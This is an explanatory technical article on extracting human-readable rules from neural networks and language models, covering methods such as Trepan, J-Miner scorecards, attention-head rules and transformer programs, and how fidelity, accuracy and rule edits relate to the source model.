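# Inspecting and editing human-readable rules extracted from language models

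## What an extracted rule is and what changes when someone edits it

Rule extraction turns part of what a trained neural network does into explicit statements that a person can read and a computer can run. Each statement, or rule, maps a condition on the input to an output. For example, a rule might label an e-mail as spam if it contains the words "claim your prize". Researchers have extracted rules from small neural networks since the late 1980s, and more recently they have turned to language models, the systems behind chatbots. They hope, in part, to be able to find the rule responsible for a wrong answer and change it, as people can with hand-written software but not with neural networks.

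Changing an extracted rule often doesn't change the model it came from.

### What is inside a language model

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and some probability to every other word in its vocabulary. To write text, the computer picks a word, adds it to the end and predicts again. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model can also classify texts. For example, it can be given the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and the label is whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher probability as the next word. Most rule extraction deals with classifiers, which are systems that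 give each input one of a fixed set of labels.

The model itself is a neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions fit the training text better. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion such adjustable numbers.

An activation is a value that the network computes for one particular input. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, writes the sum that arrives at unit *i* as

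$$net_i = \sum_j w_{ij} a_j + \theta_i$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit *j*, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from *j* to *i*, and $\theta_i$ is a constant called the bias. The unit squeezes this sum into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, and passes the result on. So the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change every time. Telling a chatbot that it made a mistake, for instance, does nothing to its weights. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes only the context and the activations.

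In a distributed representation, as Craven describes it, a meaningful property appears as a pattern of activation across many units, and each unit helps represent many properties. A single unit therefore usually doesn't stand for one recognisable thing, such as "this text is a complaint", and a rule about spam isn't located in any one place in the network.

A tiny network is easy to translate into rules. Craven's example has five yes/no inputs and one output unit, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The output is "yes" when the sum is above zero. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the sum is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, whatever the values of inputs 3 and 4, so "if 1 and 2 and not 5, then yes" is a valid rule. Without the condition on input 5, the rule would be wrong because the sum could fall to −3. Two more rules of this sort complete the description of the network. But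 *n* yes/no inputs allow $3^n$ candidate rules, since each input can appear in a rule, appear negated or be absent. That makes 243 candidates for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

### A pattern, a scorecard and a program

Rules extracted from language models look quite different from one project to the next. The simplest are text patterns, which describe a shape of characters. Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, present a system in which a language model writes such patterns. One of them picks out case numbers in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights:

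`(?:no\.?\s*)(\d{4,6}/\d{2,4})`

The pattern matches "no" followed by an optional full stop, optional space, four to six digits, a slash, and two to four digits. It finds "no. 6210/73" but misses "nos. 6210/73 and 6877/75", because the "s" comes where the pattern allows only a full stop, a space or a digit. Anyone who knows the notation can see the cause and fix it.

A weighted checklist, or scorecard, awards points for each property a text has and adds them up. Let $c_j$ be 1 if property *j* is present and 0 if not. The score is

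$$z = b + w_1c_1 + \dots + w_Kc_K$$

and the label is "yes" when *z* is above zero. Take a scorecard for spotting negative reviews that starts at −1, adds 2 for "worse" and subtracts 1.5 for "amazing" (invented numbers). A review with both words scores −0.5, so it does not count as negative. A person who disagrees can cut the deduction for "amazing" to 0.5, and the score becomes +0.5. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, fit scorecards of this kind to classifiers, except that their checklist items are internal activations with words for names.

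A rule can also be a short program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) in such a way that they could convert the result into Python code. In one of their tasks the input is a sequence such as "a 3 b 1 a", and the right output for the last letter is the number that followed the same letter earlier, here 3. The code does this in two steps. It first notes, for every position, which token stands just before it, with lines like this one, which makes position 4 look at position 3:

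```
if q_position in {4}:
    return k_position == 3
```

Then, for each letter, it finds the nearest position whose preceding token is that same letter, and copies what stands there.

### From outside the network or from inside it

There are two basic ways to extract rules from a neural network. "Pedagogical" methods feed in inputs and record the outputs, while "decompositional" methods work from the weights and activations. These names go back to a classification in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988. Research increased sharply in the 1990s and then declined, which the review tentatively attributes to falling interest in neural networks generally, but it has recently revived.

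Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents Trepan, the best-known sealed-box method of that period. Trepan uses examples labeled by the network to build a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a label. Ordinary tree-building methods run out of examples in the deeper branches, so Trepan generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and has the network label those as well. This lets it choose every question using at least 1,000 examples. Because Trepan needs only the network's answers, it works on any model that someone can query.

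Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, translated imperfect hand-written rules into a network, trained it on examples to correct them, and then extracted the corrected rules. They extracted rules one unit at a time, grouping incoming connections of similar weight and writing the unit's behaviour as a count, such as "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A". The method assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training leaves each unit's meaning roughly intact. The second assumption is reasonable when researchers build the network from named rules. They conceded that extraction from an arbitrary network is far harder.

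*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* addresses that harder case. Thrun argued that individual units in distributed representations typically do not stand for clear logical entities, which makes it hard to translate a network into rules unit by unit. Thrun's method instead analysed the network as a whole and proved mathematically that each rule held, but it needed many rules. For a small network that modelled a robot arm, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the possible arm positions, and the first 10,000 covered only 84.4%. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact, accurate rule sets exist for arbitrary networks.

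Some recent work on model internals doesn't try to translate every unit. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) pick one layer, select the units whose activations best separate one class from the others, and give each a threshold, which turns it into a yes/no condition. They then join the conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Someone still has to work out what each condition means in terms of the text, which is a separate step with its own errors.

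### How to score a set of rules

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the rules or the model answer correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the source model, the neural model they were extracted from. Rules that matched every answer, including the mistakes, would have 100% fidelity. Researchers measure both on held-out data, which are examples reserved for testing.

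On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the network classified 84.5% of held-out patients correctly, the extracted tree classified 81.8% correctly, and the two agreed on 94.1%. The rules and the model can differ in accuracy only on inputs where their answers differ, so the accuracy gap (2.7 points here) cannot exceed the share of disagreements (5.9 points).

Many rule sets answer only some inputs, and accuracy alone doesn't separate wrong answers from missing ones. In one RuleChef test on 200 customer questions to a bank, the rules answered 125 questions and got 122 right. Precision is the share of the answers given that are right, here 122 of 125, or 97.6%. Recall is the share of all questions that the rules answered correctly, here 122 of 200, or 61.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is closer to the lower of the two. Here it is 75.1%. The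 language model that wrote the rules scored 98.0% on all three measures when Kovács and colleagues gave it the same questions directly.

### Replacing, describing, translating

What an edit to a rule achieves depends on which of three jobs the rules are doing.

Extracted rules can replace the model for some inputs. RuleChef usually learns rules from labelled examples, but it can also learn them from an existing model's recorded answers, which makes them extracted rules in the strict sense. In the bank test, after processing 50 of the model's answers, RuleChef had 40 rules that could answer about half of the questions with a precision of 96.0%. The model answered the rest. Editing a rule changes the answers users get as soon as the edit goes live. Kovács and colleagues attached a one-sentence note to a faulty rule, explaining that figures like 1432/03 are case numbers and not quantities, and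 the system rewrote the rule. Such edits don't correct the model's errors on the questions it still answers.

Rules can also merely describe the model. The model does all the answering, and the rules stand beside it as an account of what it does. This is how J-Miner starts out: the classifier stays frozen, and the scorecard imitates it. Here a rule edit changes nothing in the model. Someone who strikes "amazing" off the checklist has a different checklist and the same classifier, and quite possibly a less faithful account of it than before. Moving a road on a map does not move the road. (The owner of the edited checklist may of course decide to run it in place of the classifier, but then it has become a replacement, and its own accuracy is what counts.)

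The remaining possibility is an exact translation, such as the Python code of Friedman and colleagues, which gives the same output as the network on every input. Exact translations tend to be harder to read. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, prove that any transformer of a certain type has an exact equivalent in program form if one of its internal steps behaves linearly. But the size of that program grows exponentially with the size of the network, so they prune it. They accept the shorter program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs, a measure of fidelity they call "match accuracy". The program a person reads is therefore again a description of the network rather than an exact translation, though often a very good one.

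Editing an exact translation changes the program but not the network, so the two then give different outputs on any input the edit affects. In this case there is at least a plausible way to carry the edit back into the network. Friedman and colleagues modelled their code on RASP, a programming language for transformer operations, and a compiler called Tracr can turn RASP programs into transformer weights. For a network trained in the ordinary way, nobody has a comparable compiler that takes an edited description and returns the same network with only that change.

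### When a repair pays

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 texts correctly and the rules extracted from it label 880 correctly. A reviewer repairs a bad rule, which corrects 30 texts without breaking any others, so the rules now label 910 correctly. That is a gain of three percentage points, but anyone who switches from the classifier to the repaired rules still gets 40 fewer texts right. The repairs would have to correct a net 70 texts to match the original classifier.

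The effect of the repair also depends on whether the classifier labels those 30 texts correctly. Assume there are only two possible labels. If the classifier already had all 30 right, fidelity rises by three points. The reviewer has fixed an error in the extraction, and the correction can't improve the classifier. If the classifier had all 30 wrong (it has 50 wrong in total), fidelity falls by three points. This case is the valuable one because the reviewer now has a correction that the classifier lacks. Transferring it into the classifier without side effects would raise the score from 950 to 980.

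Replacing a model with hand-corrected rules is worthwhile only if the correction gains more than the fidelity lost in going from the model to the rules. In the example it does not, because the correction gains 30 texts and the switch to rules loses 70. If the correction can be put back into the model, it can gain the 30 texts without losing the 70.

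## How closely extracted rules match the model

Extracted rules can be almost as accurate as the model they imitate, or much less accurate. J-Miner, the system mentioned above, fits scorecards to a classifier's internal activations. Its rules are as accurate as the classifier on spam text messages, but on sarcastic headlines they get 15 more texts in every hundred wrong than the classifier does. Gao and colleagues measured J-Miner's fidelity on nine tasks without editing the rules, so their figures describe the rules before any attempt to improve them.

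The main source models are copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights, each trained further on one task. Six of the tasks have two possible labels: spam or not in text messages, positive or negative sentiment in tweets and in IMDB film reviews, formal or informal sentences, toxic or harmless online comments, and sarcastic or sincere headlines. The classifiers correctly labeled between 85.5% and 98.0% of held-out texts (300 for spam, 600 for each of the others).

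### From activations to a scorecard

J-Miner first has to put names on activations. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for every token it processes, and each layer updates that list. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read the list as words, which they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they estimate how a small change to the list would alter the model's final activations, at that token and at later ones, and they average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$. To read an activation $h$, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the step that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

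$$r = U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and $U$ is the model's table for converting activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, in an average context. The lens can only identify concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. J-Miner uses only the last ten of the classifier's 24 layers.

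J-Miner keeps the three top-scoring words at every token in each of those layers. It removes label words such as "spam" and "positive", which would reveal the verdict, and combines the rest into one list for the whole text. Each word on that list counts as "on" for the text, regardless of where or how often it made the top three. J-Miner then removes words that are on in fewer than 3% of texts, leaving between 521 and 6,550 candidate variables, depending on the task.

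To choose among them, J-Miner compares trigger rates. Let $\pi_1(v)$ be the share of texts in which variable *v* is on, among the texts that the classifier labels 1, and let $\pi_0(v)$ be the same share among the texts that it labels 0. The gap between them is

$$\Delta(v) = |\pi_1(v) - \pi_0(v)|$$

Suppose "bad" is on in 70% of the tweets that the classifier labels negative and in 10% of those it labels positive (invented numbers). The gap, $\Delta(v)$, is 0.6. A rule that predicts negative only when "bad" is on would agree with the classifier on 70% of the negative tweets and 90% of the positive ones, which averages 80%. Gao and colleagues prove that the best one-variable rule scores $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Delta(v)$ on this average, so ranking variables by the gap is the same as ranking them by how well each would do alone.

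The ranking ignores overlap between variables. If "bad" and "worse" tend to be active together, the second adds less than expected from its gap alone. Ignoring overlap seems to lower fidelity only slightly, at least for pairs. The two top-ranked variables reached 81.1% fidelity on average, compared with 82.1% for the best pairs from an exhaustive search.

J-Miner then uses the top 16 variables to fit two kinds of rule. One is a Boolean rule, which joins at most five conditions with "and", "or" and "not". J-Miner searches for the one that agrees most often with the classifier. The other is a scorecard of the form given earlier, with the 16 variables as its properties and label 1 as its "yes". Logistic regression, a standard method, chooses the weights so that the score *z* tends to be above zero where the classifier answers 1 and below zero where it answers 0. Both rules are fitted to the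 classifier's answers, whether or not those answers are correct. J-Miner fixes the variables and weights before testing the rule on the held-out texts.

For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the sentiment scorecard and the classifier both predict "negative". The scorecard's variables "amazing", "bad" and "worse" are all on. "Amazing" has a positive weight, but the negative weights of "bad" and "worse" outweigh it. The total is −2.255, which is below zero, so the scorecard predicts "negative". The Boolean rule for the same task makes the same prediction because it predicts "positive" only when "bad" and "worse" are both off.

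Of those three words, only "bad" is in the tweet. The lens found "amazing" at "soooo".

### How good the match is

For the six two-label tasks, the table gives fidelity in the second to fourth columns and accuracy in the last two, all in per cent.

| Task | 1 variable | 16 variables | 16 literal words | Classifier's accuracy | 16-variable scorecard's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
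| Tweet sentiment | 69.8 | 84.3 | 62.3 | 90.5 | 80.8 |
| Formality | 83.3 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 92.5 |
| Film reviews | 76.0 | 89.5 | 69.8 | 94.5 | 88.0 |
| Toxicity | 77.8 | 90.5 | 61.0 | 85.5 | 84.3 |
| Sarcasm | 58.3 | 75.0 | 66.3 | 88.8 | 73.8 |
| Mean | 76.7 | 88.8 | 71.7 | 92.0 | 86.3 |

A single variable reproduces 76.7% of the classifiers' answers on average, while always giving the classifier's most common answer would match 50.0% to 57.2%, depending on the task. Each added variable helps less as the list grows. Eight variables reproduce 87.1% of the answers and 16 reproduce 88.8%, but going from 16 to 64 adds only another two and a half points.

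The literal-word column comes from a baseline that Gao and colleagues built with the same ranking and fitting procedure, but with words from the text as its variables. It does nearly as well on spam, where words like "cash" and "click" are strong clues, but much worse on the other tasks. Even 32 literal words did worse than one internal variable on the five tasks that had enough words to compare.

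The scorecard matches the classifier least closely on sarcasm, agreeing on only three out of four headlines, even though the classifier handles sarcasm about as well as it handles tweets. The classifier probably relies on how words combine, which a sum of points can't express. Lengthening the scorecard to 64 variables helps somewhat, raising agreement to 82.8%. The Boolean rule could in principle capture combinations, but it agrees with the classifier only 69.3% of the time, perhaps because five conditions are too few.

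Results are mixed on tasks with more than two labels. Fidelity was 99.3% for sorting voice-assistant requests into three types and 86.3% for seven types. On HateXplain, a set of hateful, offensive and harmless posts, it was only 66.0%, compared with 65.3% for literal words. Gao and colleagues also repeated four of the two-label tasks with classifiers built on six models from four families. The largest Qwen model had four billion weights. Fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3% and was always at least 11.5 points higher than for literal words. These models are all small by current standards, and the experiments don't show whether 16 variables would match a much larger one as closely.

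Gao and colleagues tested whether the variables merely restate the verdict, since "bad" could be active everywhere once the classifier has settled on "negative". They fitted scorecards to the readings from layer 14 alone, and these scorecards reached 83.0% to 89.0% fidelity on tweets, film reviews and toxicity. At the same layer, the label read at the token where the classifier gives its answer matched the final verdict only 54.7% to 60.3% of the time. This supports the view that the variables hold evidence the classifier has not yet weighed, though the verdict could already exist at other tokens by that layer.

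### A variable called "amazing"

When a variable in such a scorecard is on, its name usually doesn't appear in the text, though a reader would naturally take "amazing" to mean that the text contains the word "amazing". Across the six tasks, the name appeared in only 9.8% of these cases, ranging from 1.5% for toxicity to 27.0% for formality.

Nearly all of the useful signal comes from these non-literal cases. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards and counted a variable as on only if its name was missing from the text, mean fidelity was 88.6%, practically the same as before. Counting only the literal matches lowered it to 63.3%, below the literal-word baseline.

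The lens's words show what an activation makes the model more likely to say, and "soooo" apparently makes this classifier more likely to say "amazing" even when the next word is "bad". A reviewer who sees "amazing" add points to a complaint may well want to delete that variable. But it might help the classifier on tweets like "soooo good", and the reviewer can't tell from the name alone. In the Boolean rules, "not amazing" means only that the word was never in the top three at any token, not that the text calls something mediocre. Some readings even come from punctuation marks, and ignoring all tokens without letters or digits lowered fidelity on toxicity from 90.5% to 84.7%.

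A reviewer can at least check where in a text a variable was active, and Gao and colleagues tested whether those places matter to the classifier. In each text, they deleted the words where the variable that contributed most to the score was active. They predicted that the classifier would then lean less towards label 1 if the variable had raised the score, and more if it had lowered it. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random words from the same text. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was active at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed both the classifier's and the scorecard's classification from toxic to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" changed neither.

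Across the six tasks, the classifier moved in the predicted direction after about 61% of the targeted deletions and 48% of the random ones, a difference of 12.45 percentage points. So in roughly two texts out of five, deleting the scorecard's main piece of evidence moved the classifier the wrong way or made no difference. The test also covered only the 63% of texts where a clean deletion was possible. Deleting words switches several variables at once (in the toxic comment, three others went off together with "hate"), so the test shows that the scorecard points to relevant words, but it can't show that the classifier uses a "hate" variable in the way the scorecard does.

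### Where the scorecard's mistakes come from

The task-by-task figures are detailed enough to sort the scorecards' mistakes by origin. On the 3,300 held-out texts, the classifiers made 281 mistakes and the 16-variable scorecards made 488. Of those 488, the scorecards copied 186 from the classifiers. The other 302 are new, on texts that the classifier labelled correctly. (The scorecards also got 95 texts right that the classifiers got wrong.)

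If a reviewer corrected every mistake in the scorecards, about 62% of the corrections would only restore the answer the classifier already gives. The rest would fix the 186 mistakes that the scorecards copied from the classifier.

Better weights don't seem to fix the copied mistakes. Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables for each task but refitted the weights to the dataset's correct labels instead of the classifier's answers. The number of copied mistakes fell from 186 to 179, or from 66.2% to 63.7% of the classifiers' mistakes. The literal-word scorecards copied 50.9%, about as many as random guessing would.

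The most likely explanation is that the mistakes are in the variables. Suppose the classifier's activations represent the headline "great, another delay" as praise, which turns on a variable such as "happy". Changing the scorecard's weight on "happy" would also affect every other headline where the variable is on, and the weight is mostly right for those. Fixing the mistake would mean changing when "happy" turns on, which depends on the classifier's weights. A reviewer who adjusts the scorecard's weights should therefore expect little improvement over the classifier.

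Another possible explanation is that the refit had almost the same targets as the original fit, which would have left little room for a different result. For the six two-label tasks, J-Miner fits its rules on the classifier's own training texts plus a smaller validation set. A classifier usually gets its training texts right, so the correct labels and the classifier's answers probably matched on most of the data. The 16 variables were also chosen because they track the classifier's answers, so a variable that marks where the classifier goes wrong was unlikely to be among them. A better test would refit the rules on new texts where the classifier makes many mistakes and allow new variables to be chosen.

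### Features without names

The lens is one way to get variables out of a network. The more common way is a sparse autoencoder, which is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of features:

$$x \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j, \qquad f_j(x) \ge 0$$

Each feature is a direction $d_j$ in activation space, and $f_j(x)$ is how strongly it is present. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many features at once, so it produces a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active for any given token.

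The features in this dictionary have numbers but no names. To name one, such as feature 94, someone collects the texts that activate it most, and a person or a language model writes down what they have in common.

Gao and colleagues also tried such features in J-Miner. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of four tasks and fitted 16-variable scorecards as before. Mean fidelity was 91.7%, compared with 89.9% for the Jacobian lens and 68.0% for literal words. An older, simpler lens, which skips the matrix $J_\ell$, reached 90.8%, but only 24 of the 64 variables it picked were complete English words. The rest were fragments such as "pekt" or pieces of other scripts. The Jacobian lens picked 63 English words out of 64, so its variables were more readable than those of the older lens or the autoencoder, and its fidelity was less than two points below either. The autoencoder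 had the highest fidelity, but all its features still have to be named.

Naming a feature by its strongest examples also has a blind spot: the examples never show what switches the feature off.

### Rules for attention heads

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to do without such names and work out rules from the model's weights. (Friedman also led the work on transformer programs described earlier.) They studied GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. An attention head is the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. If $x_i$ is the activation at token *i*, the head's output at token *t* is

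$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_i)}{\sum_{m \le t}\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_m)}$$

$W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices of learned weights. The number $a_{t,i}$ is the share of attention that token *i* gets, and the shares add up to 1.

Now take one feature *u* of the head's output, from an autoencoder trained on that head. How active it is depends on $y_t^\top u$, with negative values set to zero. Replacing each $x_i$ by its own sum of features gives

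$$y_t^\top u \approx \sum_{i \le t}\sum_k a_{t,i}\, f_k(x_i)\, V(k), \qquad V(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

The value score $V(k)$ is how much input feature *k* raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. The same replacement in the exponent of $a_{t,i}$ gives a sum of terms $f_q(x_t)\,f_k(x_i)\,S(q,k)$, where

$$S(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$$

is the attention score: how strongly feature *q* at the current token draws attention to feature *k* at an earlier one. Nobody needs to run the model on any text to compute these two scores.

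The signs of $S(q,k)$ and $V(k)$ determine each rule. If $S(q,k)$ is high and $V(k)$ is positive, the output feature will activate when *k* appears earlier in the text and *q* appears at the current position. This is a skip-gram rule, a pattern of two items with a gap between them. One feature in the first layer has a high score for "If" followed at some distance by "then", and the examples that activate it most strongly all contain that pattern.

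An absence rule arises when another feature *k′* draws more attention than *k* but has a negative value score. For example, another first-layer feature normally comes on at "com" after "://", that is, at the end of web addresses. But "twitter" has a higher attention score with "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), and its value score is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". Suppose for simplicity that "twitter" and "://" share the attention equally and that both features have strength 1. The sum is then $\tfrac12(0.119) + \tfrac12(-0.007) = 0.056$, less than half of what "://" would give alone. Nearly all of this drop occurs because the attention shares add up to 1, so any attention that goes to "twitter" is taken from "://". Someone naming this feature from its strongest examples would write "web addresses" and miss the exception.

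Counting rules come from the same competition for attention. Suppose *k* occurs *m* times with a positive value score *v*, *k′* occurs *n* times with value score −*v*, and every occurrence gets equal attention. The sum is $v(m-n)/(m+n)$, which is above zero only if *k* occurs more often than *k′*. Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which the names of English-speaking Canadian cities promote "English" after "people speak" and "Montreal" suppresses it. A head can also count a single word. If *m* copies of the word compete with one neutral token, each with equal attention, the word's share of attention is $m/(m+1)$, which is a half for one copy, two thirds for two and three quarters for three. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature in GPT-2 small that behaves this way, growing stronger as the word "games" recurs.

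### How well the attention rules predict

With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of *q* and *k*. Friedman and colleagues shortlisted the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 features that attend to it most. They ranked these 10,000 pairs both by the product of the two scores and, separately, by an estimate, made on a small set of texts, of how much the output feature would change if a pair counted for less.

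The evaluation used 100 randomly chosen output features per head. For each feature, it used the texts that activated the feature most and an equal number of random texts in which the feature was inactive (100 of each according to the main text, 150 according to the appendix). The rules had to predict whether the feature was active at a particular token. They predicted "yes" if any pair on the list matched.

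Skip-gram rules did fairly well. According to the paper, around 100 pairs describe a majority of the features well. Recall rose as the lists grew. Ranking pairs by estimated effect reached a given recall with shorter lists, but with lower precision.

The precision figures are probably too high, for two reasons. A list that never predicted "yes" got a precision of 1 by convention. More importantly, the inactive examples are random texts, which rarely resemble the active ones. For example, few random texts contain a Twitter link, so a rule for web addresses that omits an exception for Twitter links loses little precision. Friedman and colleagues point out this bias.

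The paper gives the share of first-layer features with an absence rule as over a quarter in the abstract and over a third in the introduction, while the results section says a majority of features have one. The appendix shows the share rising towards the higher layers, so all three statements can be true, with the majority referring to the whole model. These shares only show that the weights contain a suitable distractor for a feature's single best pair, not whether it matters in practice. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples with a skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor, and the feature was weaker on average in those examples. For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues also added the distractor to the start of matching texts, and each extra copy weakened the feature further. They compared these texts with unpadded ones rather than with texts padded by an unrelated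 word, which would also have drawn away some attention.

F1 fell in the higher layers, and the rule lists had to be longer. In the first layer, each input feature corresponds to a particular token, so a rule can be read as a pattern of words. In higher layers, the inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, so a rule either refers to features that need their own descriptions or expands into longer patterns with three or more items. Friedman and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's features may also be the wrong building blocks for those layers.

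*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for the same model: heads in the early layers were harder to match than those in later ones. The paper covers only where a head attends, not what it passes on. For each head, the researchers gave a language model a summary of its attention on simple children's stories and had it write Python functions that predict the attention shares from the text alone. They measured success by overlap. For each token, they compared the head's real share with the predicted one, then divided the sum of the smaller shares by the sum of the larger. If a head splits its attention 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three tokens and the program puts everything on the first, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The two results needn't conflict, because a head that nearly always attends to the first token of a text is easy to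 match in this way, whatever it does with the information.

Mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Each head's score comes from the best program for it in the whole collection, which for nearly every head was a program written for a different head.

### Same answers, different workings

A stricter test than overlap is to replace an attention head's own attention shares with those computed by its program, then measure how the network performs. Hayes and colleagues did this, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing a quarter of all heads raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, by as little as 16% on average. In TinyLlama, however, switching the same heads off did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Their explanation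 is that many of the best-matched heads do very little.

Fidelity can also come from choosing the rule after the fact. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, predicted a model's next token from counts in its training data. A rule of this kind takes the last few tokens, keeps some of them, drops others and lets others stand for anything. If it keeps "the" and "dog" in "the tired dog" and lets anything stand between them, it predicts a next token *t* with probability

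$$\frac{\text{number of times "the … dog } t\text{" occurs}}{\text{number of times "the … dog" occurs with any next token}}$$

Up to seven tokens of context give 378 distinct rules. The best-fitting rule had the same top choice as the model for up to 79% of predictions on children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. But Nguyen chose that rule for each prediction by comparing all the rules with the model's actual prediction. The rules therefore can't be used without running the model, and with hundreds of attempts per token, some will match by luck. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the result a description, as opposed to an explanation, which would let us know in advance which rule applies. J-Miner meets the higher standard in this respect, since it fixes one rule before testing.

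Even a fixed rule can match the model for the wrong reasons, as another J-Miner experiment shows. Running the scorecard normally requires the classifier, because the variables come from its activations. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with 33 million weights, to predict the 16 variables directly from the text, and fed its predictions into the unchanged scorecard. On average it got 3.7 of the 16 variables wrong, and it got all 16 right on only 18.4% of texts, yet fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. For the Twilight tweet, the small network missed "amazing" and wrongly switched on seven negative variables. The score fell from −2.255 to −8.782, but the answer was still "negative". When they also trained the small network to match the classifier's outputs, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the variables became even less accurate.

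The version with the highest fidelity is useful for getting the classifier's answers with less computation, but it misleads anyone who wants to edit the scorecard, because its variables correspond least to anything in the classifier. Lowering the weight of "worse" in that version would correct how the small network handles the word without showing how the original handles it. More convincing evidence that a rule matches the classifier comes from interventions such as the head replacements above, or from switching off the neurons that the rule supposedly depends on.

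These figures are also estimates from samples. With 600 held-out texts, a fidelity of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Even agreement on all 600 would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 0.5%, and this limit applies only to texts like those in the test. At that rate, the rules and the model would disagree on 5,000 messages a day in a filter that handles a million.

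## Programs extracted from small transformers, checked on every input

Researchers can run a small enough network on every possible input, so they can measure fidelity and accuracy exactly instead of estimating them from a sample. This works for transformers that solve miniature tasks, such as sorting six numbers or counting how often each symbol occurs in a short list. Researchers can also turn some of these networks into programs that reproduce them exactly or almost exactly. These conditions are close to ideal for inspecting and correcting rules, but some programs with perfect test scores still contain errors, and the researchers who found them retrained the networks instead of editing the code.

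### Networks built to be printed as code

The most direct way to get an exact program out of a network is to restrict the network before training it. Friedman and colleagues did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs. In an ordinary transformer, the results of different layers overlap in each token's list of numbers. A Transformer Program divides this list into separate slots, each holding one named variable, such as the token itself, its position or the output of a particular attention head. Each component reads a few of these variables and writes its result to a new slot, which no other component overwrites.

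The components of a Transformer Program can do only simple things. An attention head follows a matching rule of the form "if this variable has value *a* here, find a position where that variable has value *b*", and copies a value from the closest match, or from the start of the text if nothing matches. A counting head adds up all the matches instead. Between the attention steps, the program uses lookup tables that take two variables and return a category, instead of the fairly arbitrary arithmetic of an ordinary transformer. If each variable has eight possible values, a table has 64 entries, few enough for a person to read. Finally, a classifier scores every possible answer by adding up learned numbers for the variables, and the program outputs the answer with the highest score.

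Training adjusts numbers in small steps, which is a problem when the choices are all-or-nothing, such as which variable a head reads. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option *i* a score $s_i$ and let the network use a mixture of the options, with shares

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

(Training also adds random noise to the scores.) The temperature $\tau$ falls from 3 to 0.01 during training, so the mixture gradually becomes a choice of one option. If two options have scores of 1 and 0, their shares are 58% and 42% at the start and practically 100% and 0% at the end. A script then fixes the top-scoring option for every choice and prints the resulting network as Python code, with each head as a series of "if" statements and each table as a function.

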